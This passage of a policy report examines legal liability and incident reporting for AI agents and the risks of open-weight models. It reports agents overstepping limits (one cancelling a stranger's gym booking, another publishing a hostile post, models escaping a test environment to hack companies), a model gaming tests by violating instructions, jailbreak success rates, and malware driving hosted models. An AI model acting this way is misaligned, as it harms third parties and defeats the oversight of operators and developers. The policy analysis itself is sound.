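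A harness's developers are harder to sue than a model provider. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product doesn't get the exemption. This division makes sense, because the company can test the product and buy insurance, while a volunteer who contributed one function can't. Because of the exemption, someone harmed by an agent running on a free copy of OpenClaw may have a claim only against the operator or the model's provider.

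A harness can still contribute to harm. The Decoder reports that OpenClaw's standard personality file includes the line "This file is yours to evolve," addressed to the agent. Shambaugh could argue that a harness should not let an agent rewrite its own instructions without approval, but it would be hard to prove that this setting caused the attack on him.

### What the 2026 bills would change

The pressure for new law came mainly from AI companies' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Warner cited the incident when he introduced his bill on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed letting victims of an agent's cyberattack sue its developers and deployers. He also recommended strict liability,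 meaning liability without proof of fault, for serious injuries and deaths (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the CFAA to impose criminal and civil liability on "AI agent operators" and "AI agent developers". A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could also prosecute attempts and conspiracies.

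Published summaries differ on what an operator must have done:

- 葉 describes an operator who knows that the agent will recklessly cause hacking damage. Bird apparently didn't know this.
- Mills describes someone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. On a broad reading, Bird would only have had to know that he was running the agent.
- Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), which covers Hawley's plans before the announcement, describes users who deploy an agent recklessly. The outcome would depend on which risks Bird knew about and ignored.

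The statute's wording would decide whether an ordinary hobbyist faces prosecution. Recklessness normally means that a person knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. If a legislature applies the word to software, it has to specify whose knowledge counts. It also has to define "developer", since one company may train the model, another may modify it, and volunteers may write the harness.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model, and the developer would have a reason to prevent harm that its customers don't notice. But the developer would also pay for some harm that a careful operator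 could have prevented more cheaply. The law could let the developer recover part of the money from a careless operator if someone could identify the operator.

### The gym user and Rathbun's operator

The table applies these rules to both men and machines as far as the public evidence allows, using American law for comparison.

| Legal route | Andrew Bird | MJ Rathbun's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law | A weak case for a cancellation he didn't order. A much stronger one if he had ordered another after learning how it worked. | No case on the known facts. The agent published through its own accounts. |
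| Negligence | He may have been careless, but the stranger's loss was tiny. | There is better evidence of carelessness, but the harm was mainly to Shambaugh's reputation. |
| Defamation | Not relevant | The most promising claim, if the post contained false statements of fact |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Depends on the standard for operators | Not relevant, because the bill concerns hacking |

Bird lives in Melbourne, so Australian law would probably apply to him. A person commits the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data only if they intend the access or change and know it is unauthorised. The offence also covers only data protected by an access control system. The gym required members to log in but let any of them cancel any reservation, so a defence lawyer could question whether the reservation was protected.

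The order of events is disputed. If the agent cancelled the reservation before Bird asked about moving up, he could hardly have intended the cancellation. If it cancelled afterwards, a prosecutor could argue that his question invited it, although asking whether something is possible is different from ordering it. His instruction to undo the change would support him in either case.

To win a defamation case, Shambaugh would have to show that the attack contained false statements of fact. American law protects opinions, which usually include calling someone a hypocrite, but not invented claims about what a person did. The operator's claim not to have read the post would not necessarily be a defence, because a private person in the United States can generally win by proving negligence, and the operator had told the agent to respond to people without asking. Leaving the post online after learning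 about it could also count against the operator.

Shambaugh would first need the operator's name. He could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub, the hosting company or the model providers to disclose their records. American courts often require some evidence for the claim before ordering disclosure, to protect people who criticise others anonymously. GitHub would have been the obvious place to start, because Shambaugh already knew the account, but an email address opened for the experiment might not have identified the operator. An agent identifier issued after a proper identity check would have given the court one issuer to ask, even after the operator had deleted the machines.

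## Deciding who must report incidents, and when

Nobody had a legal duty to report what Andrew Bird's agent did to the gym waitlist or what MJ Rathbun published about Scott Shambaugh. The public knows about these cases because Bird and Shambaugh talked about them. California and the European Union already require some AI incident reports, and New York will from 1 January 2027. But these laws mainly cover deaths and disasters, and they apply to companies that develop very large models.

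### What each possible reporter knows

| Reporter | What it knows | What it could gain by reporting | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves in tests and across many customers | Credit for openness, and help from others in fixing the problem | Sales, reputation and perhaps permission to offer the model |
| Provider | The account and the text of its requests | Protection from blame if the customer does something worse | Customers' trust, and the staff time each report takes |
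| Operator | The task, the instructions and whatever the logs contain | Help in undoing the damage, and evidence of good faith | Their account, their reputation and possibly a court case |
| Victim | The harm, and sometimes an account name | A correction, compensation or an end to the attack | Time and privacy, with a risk of provoking more attacks |

The developer and the provider are often, but not always, the same company. When someone uses Claude through Google's cloud service, Google has the customer's account, but any duty to report an incident involving the model belongs to Anthropic.

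Bird is the only person known to have reported the gym incident before journalists did. He had his agent email the software company about the flaw. Going public brought him little benefit. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that many people doubted his story because his employer sells AI products to other businesses. An operator who said nothing would have avoided the ridicule and the legal risk.

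Developers can benefit from some disclosures. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each reported that their models had hacked other companies during tests. Andrew Kay, an engineering director at the security company Illumio, told Information Age that the reports were necessary but had also served as "highly effective hype marketing". Kay isn't a neutral observer, because Illumio sells protection against break-ins, but a company that chooses what to disclose does have more reason to publicise an impressive hack than a minor incident such as a cancelled gym reservation.

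Victims may want something other than a public record. According to The Shamblog, Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account to preserve the evidence. The stranger at the gym couldn't ask for anything without knowing what had happened.

### The legal duties

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same term but sets a lower threshold for harm.

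| Law | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million |
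| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same, but theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
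| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" under the Act. The code allows 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

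All three American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and require that report to go to the police or another suitable authority. The figure for California's penalty comes from BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, and New York's starting date comes from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

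In both states, every developer of a frontier model must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty for not reporting. The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still report under the Act, though the code's fixed deadlines don't apply.

The June 2026 draft of the federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident. Read literally, it would have required developers to report every successful jailbreak. The July bill dropped that wording.

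The bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment by emergency order (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). That power could be useful in a real emergency, but it gives developers a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly.

### Testing the gym and Rathbun cases

| Legal test | Gym | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone steal or alter model weights? (all three American texts) | No | No |
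| Did a catastrophic risk cause the harm? (all three American texts) | No. One person lost a place in a queue. | No. The attack damaged one person's reputation. |
| Did loss of control cause death or injury? (SB 53 and RAISE) | No injury | No injury |
| Did the developer or user lose control, even without injury? (FRONTIER) | Arguable | Harder to argue, because the operator could still give it instructions |
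| Did the model deceive its developer to escape controls? (all three American texts) | No. The agent told Bird what it had done. | No known deception of a developer |
| Was there a death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment? (EU) | No | No |
| Was there a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights? (EU) | Very unlikely | Arguable on privacy grounds, but the case has no known link to the EU |

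The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control". Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model that evades the control of its developer "or a user", so someone could argue that Bird lost control when his agent cancelled a reservation without being told to. On that reading, a developer would also have to report Summer Yue's deleted emails and Chris Boyd's 500 messages, if the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A more sensible reading would limit the term to cases where neither the developer nor the user can stop the model. Neither main case would then count, because the provider could have closed the account.

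Both cases therefore fall outside the laws already passed because the harm was not serious enough. In a worse case, it would matter who has to report. Suppose Bird's agent had cancelled a hospital appointment and the patient had died. A regulator could argue that a loss of control had caused the death, but Anthropic would have to report it only after finding out. None of the three American texts would require Bird, the hospital or the patient's family to report it.

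Lowering the harm threshold would do little unless the developer had a way to learn of incidents. No public evidence shows that Anthropic knew about the gym incident before the press did. Neither Anthropic nor the software company had answered requests for comment when Bonk (2026) reported on it in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

The EU Act requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to tell the developer and the authorities about serious incidents. A gym-booking agent isn't on the high-risk list, and the Act's exemption for personal use would cover Bird anyway.

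Members of the public can send reports under all three American texts, but officials have to review only those from developers. The state forms cover the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Shambaugh could not have given a qualifying reason, because the hostile blog post was not a critical safety incident. The forms don't have to cover the agent's account name or the website where it acted, which a victim is more likely to know.

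A victim also can't use the system to find out what a developer has reported. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. From 2028, New York's office will send anonymous summaries to the governor and legislative leaders, and the FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries for Congress and the president.

### Delays before anyone reports

A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident doesn't limit how long discovery can take. If an agent causes harm on 1 July and the developer finds out on 1 September, the report is due on 4 September in New York and 16 September in California, 65 and 77 days after the harm.

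A developer can miss an incident even when it runs the model itself. SBS News reported that Anthropic's models had compromised the systems of three organisations during internal tests. Anthropic discovered this only through a review it began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

In those cases Anthropic had set the tasks and could examine the test records. With a home agent, it would have only API traffic, mixed in with every other customer's. A reporting law therefore needs to require developers to look for incidents, as well as set a deadline for reporting them. The EU code recommends that signatories check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents directly. A developer doing this would have found the gym case on the day ABC published it, but that was four months after the cancellation.

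### Reporting dangerous users to the police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. According to The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the account and some wanted to alert the police. OpenAI decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent plan to hurt people, which was its test for contacting the police. It contacted them after the shooting and later found that the attacker had opened a second account.

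Canadian privacy law already let companies disclose personal information in an emergency that threatened someone's life, health or security, but left the decision to them. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national standard on when AI companies must contact the police.

OpenAI promised to refer more cases, including some in which the user hadn't named a target, method or time. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said it would have referred the attacker's account under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, while victims' families were suing the company. OpenAI's changes were voluntary then, and Canada had not yet made referral a legal duty.

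The argument for a duty to report is that OpenAI, a private company, had information the police lacked and decided what to do with it under a test it wrote itself. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which their owner later got back. Even so, a warning might have led the police to look again.

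Opponents have good reasons to worry about a broad duty to report. People write violent fiction, and people who want help describe frightening thoughts. Some would stop asking for help if a chatbot might call the police, and an unexpected police visit can itself be dangerous. Providers also have customers in many countries, and a government could use the same duty to find its critics.

A duty to report threats of violence would rarely apply to a home agent, because an operator can cause harm without describing a plan to hurt someone. It would not have covered Bird or MJ Rathbun's operator. A legislature could instead require providers to report customers whose agents break into computers. That would cover the criminal who used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, but a loosely written rule would also cover Bird, whose agent altered a gym's records without permission. The rule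 would need to require serious damage or clear evidence of intent.

A reporting rule would also have to specify how sure a provider must be before reporting an account. If providers had to report every account flagged by the example detector described earlier, about 98% of reports would be about harmless customers.

### How banks came to file millions of reports

American banks must send a suspicious-activity report to FinCEN, an agency of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. They may not tell the customer about the report. The law protects them from civil suits over a report, but a bank that misses suspicious transactions can pay heavily. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its controls against money laundering. Bank employees who are unsure whether a transaction is suspicious therefore have a strong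 reason to report it.

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, more than 12,000 a day. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports in 2017. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement.

- Reports per alert: 640,000 ÷ 16 million = 4 per cent
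- Reports with a follow-up, if the median held for all of them: 640,000 × 4 per cent = 25,600
- Alerts for each follow-up: 16 million ÷ 25,600 = 625

The institute wants lighter reporting rules, and its measure misses some uses of the reports because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. American tax investigators have found earlier bank reports on most of the people they recommend for prosecution, so a report that looks useless when the bank files it may help years later.

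That makes a large archive valuable to the police, but an archive of agent transcripts would reveal much more than a list of payments. The limits suggested earlier for sharing between providers would suit these reports too. A person should confirm the misuse before any report goes out, and the report should leave out the transcript unless a court orders its release.

The FRONTIER Act could create the same incentive to over-report. Because it leaves "loss of control" undefined and carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day, a cautious lawyer might send the government a report every time an agent ignored an instruction. Officials would then have to pick out the reports of dangerous models from thousands about deleted emails and unwanted text messages. It would help to define the term precisely and to tell companies which of their reports were useful. FinCEN's critics have long complained that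 banks receive too little of this feedback.

### Lighter ways to collect reports

Reporting schemes with no penalty for silence can accept smaller incidents, but they still depend on someone knowing what happened on a home machine.

| Design | Who would report | What it needs in order to learn of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss scheme | The operator | The operator has to notice the problem, have a record of it and trust the promise of protection. |
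| Public database | Anyone, though most entries come from news stories | Someone has to publish or submit an account. |
| Contact at each provider | The victim or the affected website | The victim has to suspect an agent, and the provider has to find the matching traffic before it deletes its logs. |

Aviation has the best-known near-miss scheme. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and other workers have sent confidential accounts of mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reports go to NASA, which removes the names, rather than directly to the agency that punishes pilots. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but crimes and accidents aren't protected. NASA has received more than two million reports.

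A similar scheme might have produced a fuller account of the gym incident. Bird's post left out that the agent had cancelled someone's reservation, which he might have included in a confidential report. A harness could make reporting easy with a button that gathers the agent's recent actions and removes private text. Reports of near misses would also be useful. In Aikido's experiment, the agent got around the booking limit far more often than it cancelled a reservation, so most warning signs came without harm to another customer.

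Hobbyists have less to gain from reporting than pilots, who report partly to protect their licences. A provider could offer a similar incentive by promising not to close the account of an operator who promptly reports an accident, which might persuade people like Bird to report. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward only after six days, and anonymously, so they probably would not have reported to a scheme that required a name.

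Public databases already accept incidents far below the legal thresholds. The AI Incident Database lists both main cases and takes submissions from anyone. The OECD's automated monitor also classed the gym case as an incident. According to its AI-generated summary of news coverage, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, the agent cancelled the reservation to move its owner up the waitlist, although the order of events is in dispute.

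Researchers can use these databases to find patterns among cases that have become public, but not to measure how often home agents cause harm, because the entries depend on what journalists notice and victims choose to publish. The Australian government also relied on the press. ASD published its note the day after ABC's story and cited the story as its source. In the note, ASD advises individuals and online services on preventing such incidents but doesn't ask them to report any.

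A contact at each provider would be the most useful of the three for victims, since the provider can stop the agent. Laws in California and New York, and the FRONTIER Act, already require developers to publish a way to contact them when they release a frontier model, but they don't require anyone to answer. A stronger rule could require the provider to acknowledge a complaint, preserve the relevant logs, investigate and report back.

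The provider could often find the right account without knowing the operator's name. If a model wrote the attack on Shambaugh, the model's provider could have searched its logs for a distinctive sentence from the post. The operator used several providers, so a shared form that sent the complaint to all of them would have saved Shambaugh from guessing which one to contact. In the gym case, the software company could have supplied the time of the cancellation and the web address involved, and Anthropic could have searched for a matching tool call. Both searches would have to happen before the provider deleted its logs, and neither would work for customers with zero data retention.

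Some complaints would be malicious. A company that disliked a truthful article could claim that an agent had harassed it and try to get the author's account closed. The provider should therefore hear from the operator before taking permanent action, and keep the operator's name private unless a court orders disclosure. If the agent were still causing serious harm, the provider could suspend it while investigating.

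The stranger at the gym could have complained only after learning of the cancellation. The email with a restore link, described earlier, would have been enough notice, because once the stranger complained, the gym could have checked its own records and contacted the provider.

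## Agents built on downloadable models

If an operator runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no provider can read the agent's requests, close the account or ask for identification. Outsiders can then stop the agent only through its network connection, the websites it visits and the payments it makes.

A developer can't take back a model after publishing its weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that anyone can then copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. The institute also lists good reasons to want such models: operators can keep their data private, no company can withdraw the model, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

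### Three places to run the model

The operator doesn't have to own the hardware. They can rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. They can also pay a third-party host, a company that runs other developers' open-weight models and sells access through an API.

| Where the model runs | What an outside company knows | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Home machine | Nothing about the requests to the model. The internet provider sees only the agent's other traffic. | It can't stop the model. |
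| Rented GPUs | The customer's account and payments, the chips and hours used, and the volume of network traffic | It can shut the machines down, whatever model they run. |
| Third-party host | The account and the text of every request | It can filter requests, slow the account or close it. |

A third-party host has much the same evidence and powers as OpenAI or Anthropic, but many companies can offer the same model, so a customer banned by one can get equivalent answers from another. A GPU rental company knows far less. Ansari adds that the rental company's records don't cover computers on the customer's premises or work the customer sends to a competitor.

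### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters have to fit in fast memory for it to run at a useful speed. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Compressing each parameter from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed by three-quarters but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

- 30 billion parameters at 4 bits: 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB
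- 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits: 1 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory, according to *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Korean news site Wikitree (송, 2026).

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | RTX 5090 cards needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
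| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 16 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 44 |

An agent also needs memory for its context, because the model stores intermediate results for every token. A 30-billion-parameter model with 48 layers might store 1,024 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, or about 0.1 MB per token. A 50,000-token request then adds 5 GB, bringing the total to 20 GB, which still fits on the card. A 200,000-token request would add 20 GB and would not fit.

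A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different ones. An enthusiast can keep part of a model in slower memory or link several computers together, but this slows every step the agent takes.

Renting enough hardware is expensive for one person. Two servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, have 2,256 GB of memory in total, enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, they would cost $1,152 a day. Moonshot's API charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A heavily used agent that reads 9.8 million tokens and writes 200,000 each day would cost about $22 a day through the API, before any discount for repeated text.

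Most individuals who want the strongest open-weight models will therefore buy access from a company that can see their requests. A criminal group running many agents could avoid this by sharing the cost of rented servers.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The size of the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on which models and abilities the researcher compares. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

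Epoch AI, a research group, averaged the gap in general ability over several months. *How far behind are open models?* instead separates nine benchmarks with public questions from eight with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch AI index for cybersecurity. The leading open-weight model on that index is GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu. AISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on short tasks and long simulated attacks.

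| Comparison | Gap | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model against best closed model | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, against best closed model | 177 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
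| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry, October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long ones | AISI, 2026 |
| Models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI, August 2025 |

The last row matters most for a model that runs entirely at home, but its figure is the oldest, and Epoch AI has not published a newer one for consumer hardware. Epoch AI warned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the real gap may be longer. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) nevertheless concluded that any new frontier capability would probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

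In mid-2026, Osman predicted that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released in December 2025. If both are right, a gaming card will run a model that capable about two years after GPT-5.2 came out. This is one speaker's forecast, but it is a reason not to plan around a fixed delay of a year.

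### What benchmarks miss about long tasks

A model can answer difficult questions and still fail at a job with many steps. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was behind the best models of its time.

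AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. The simulation had no defenders, so an agent might do worse in a real attack. However, AISI thinks a more carefully tuned set-up could have somewhat improved the open-weight models' results.

A score also may not show how an agent reached its goal. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks but violated instructions in separate tests. A benchmark that marks only the final answer would reward that behaviour. An agent that behaved this way could get an operator like Andrew Bird into a gym class by disadvantaging another member.

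Home operators may also get worse results than the benchmarks suggest if they compress the model or shorten its context. But a model doesn't have to be near the frontier to write a hostile blog post, so these limitations give little protection against an agent like MJ Rathbun.

### Attacks with open-weight models

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG and linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28. The malware sent plain-language instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model hosted through Hugging Face. The model returned Windows commands, which the malware used to gather information about the computer and copy documents.

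At 4 bits, that model's parameters take up 16 GB, more than an attacker could expect to find free on an ordinary office computer. The attackers avoided this problem by using a hosted model. The host could revoke their API keys, so they included many keys in the program. CERT-UA discovered the campaign through emails carrying the malware, not through monitoring of the model.

The security firm ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write scripts for searching, copying and encrypting files. Researchers at New York University then said it was their prototype, and no attacks using it are known. ESET pointed out that an attacker could run the model on their own server and forward requests to it from the victim's network, so no outside model provider would see the prompts. The victim would have to rely on backups and on security software that detects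 the encryption.

Newer models can do much harder work. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

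That was an experiment, and Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. But someone who already ran a popular website, or had broken into one, would already have visitors.

### Do strict API rules drive operators to open models?

If a provider demands a passport or blocks useful requests, an operator may switch to a model without these restrictions. The best published example is a platform that helped life scientists with the chikungunya virus. Its developers used more permissive models for the biology prompts that Claude would refuse.

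Other cases suggest the opposite. After Anthropic banned that platform's accounts, the operator regained access within days. Chinese labs opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to keep using Claude, although they had their own models. The labs were unusual customers because they wanted a rival's answers for training, but the platform's operator had a choice of models and still wanted Claude for part of the work.

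Many people also choose open-weight models because they are cheaper. In AISI's tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will take a growing share of repetitive automation work and attributes the long-term trend mainly to economics.

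A rise in the use of open-weight models would not prove that API rules had driven people away. To find out, hosts of these models could compare their traffic before, during and after the 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 that began in June 2026, and ask new customers why they had come.

Whether a strict ID rule for closed models reduces harm depends on how many people switch to open-weight models and how much capability they lose by switching. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a closed model, and 20 would succeed if nobody intervened. The provider stops half of those 20, so ten succeed. If the ID rule then drives all 100 to a weaker open-weight model, where no provider can stop them, and 12 succeed, the rule has increased harm. If 50 of the 100 give up instead of switching, only six succeed.

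These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how strict rules can do more than move the problem. Some people will give up, and others will get a less capable agent. A strict rule is most likely to make matters worse when it annoys many customers, the open-weight alternative is nearly as good, and the provider had been catching much of the misuse. This is another reason to reserve the strictest checks for the most dangerous capabilities.

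### Safeguards before release

Developers could publish safer open-weight models than they do now. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They published the results through Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but other tests of open-weight models also found weak protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks but complied after testers asked again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

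CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop attacks, but that it appeared better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks and attempts to hijack an agent. Resistance to hijacking could protect a careless hobbyist whose agent reads a malicious email.

The main objection to requiring safeguards is that a skilled user can remove them. Ansari explains that fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model, while those outside it, such as a host's filters, can survive. Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025, researchers at AISI and the non-profit lab EleutherAI found that models trained without certain biological texts resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. This approach is less promising for preventing hacking, because the knowledge of code that an attacker needs to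 exploit a flaw also helps a programmer fix it.

Testing is useful even when a model's safeguards won't last, because it can warn defenders about what the model can do, but the warning has to come early enough for them to prepare. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, but CAISI didn't publish its assessment of the model's hacking abilities until 17 September. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. A rule could require a longer interval between API access and the release of weights, and give government testers access during it.

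The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover the systemic-risk duties for models above the Act's compute threshold. Those duties are hard to enforce against a developer with no staff or assets in Europe once copies of the model are online.

### Duties on hosts and GPU rental companies

A legislature could give third-party hosts the same duties as other API providers. A host could filter dangerous requests, keep logs for the most capable models and answer complaints from victims, even if the developer had published the model without safeguards. Many operators would turn to such a host because of the cost of running a very large model themselves.

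But a country can enforce these duties only on hosts it can reach. A customer can avoid the duties by sending the same prompts to a host abroad or by renting GPUs and running the model privately. Strict duties could also drive away hospitals and law firms that chose an open-weight model to keep their records confidential. Hosts could offer them a zero-retention service, as some closed providers do, but investigators would then lose evidence from those accounts.

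Rental companies could check who their customers are, as proposals for cloud training already suggest, but they would struggle to identify dangerous work from usage figures. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the $1,000 spent on each Firefox attack would pay for 333 GPU-hours, or less than two days on a server with eight GPUs. Thousands of ordinary businesses rent more than that. A threshold low enough to catch such a job would make a rental company investigate much of its legitimate business.

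An off-switch would be more useful. If a victim or the police could link an attack to a rented server and report it, the rental company could stop the agent and preserve its files. A duty to respond quickly to such reports would also have applied to the company that rented a server to Rathbun's operator.

### Limits on release

A stricter law would forbid developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of danger. Its supporters can point out that every other control gets harder to apply after release and that nobody can recall a model if the tests turn out to be wrong.

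Lambert made the best-known case against this fear in early October. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", followed later that month. On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive work ahead.

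A month with few reported attacks is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 has done little harm, since attackers need time to prepare and victims may take more than a month to notice a break-in. A rise in disclosed flaws is also weak evidence of harm, because defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws. Neither shows whether GLM-5.3 gave criminals much that they couldn't already get from closed models or stolen accounts.

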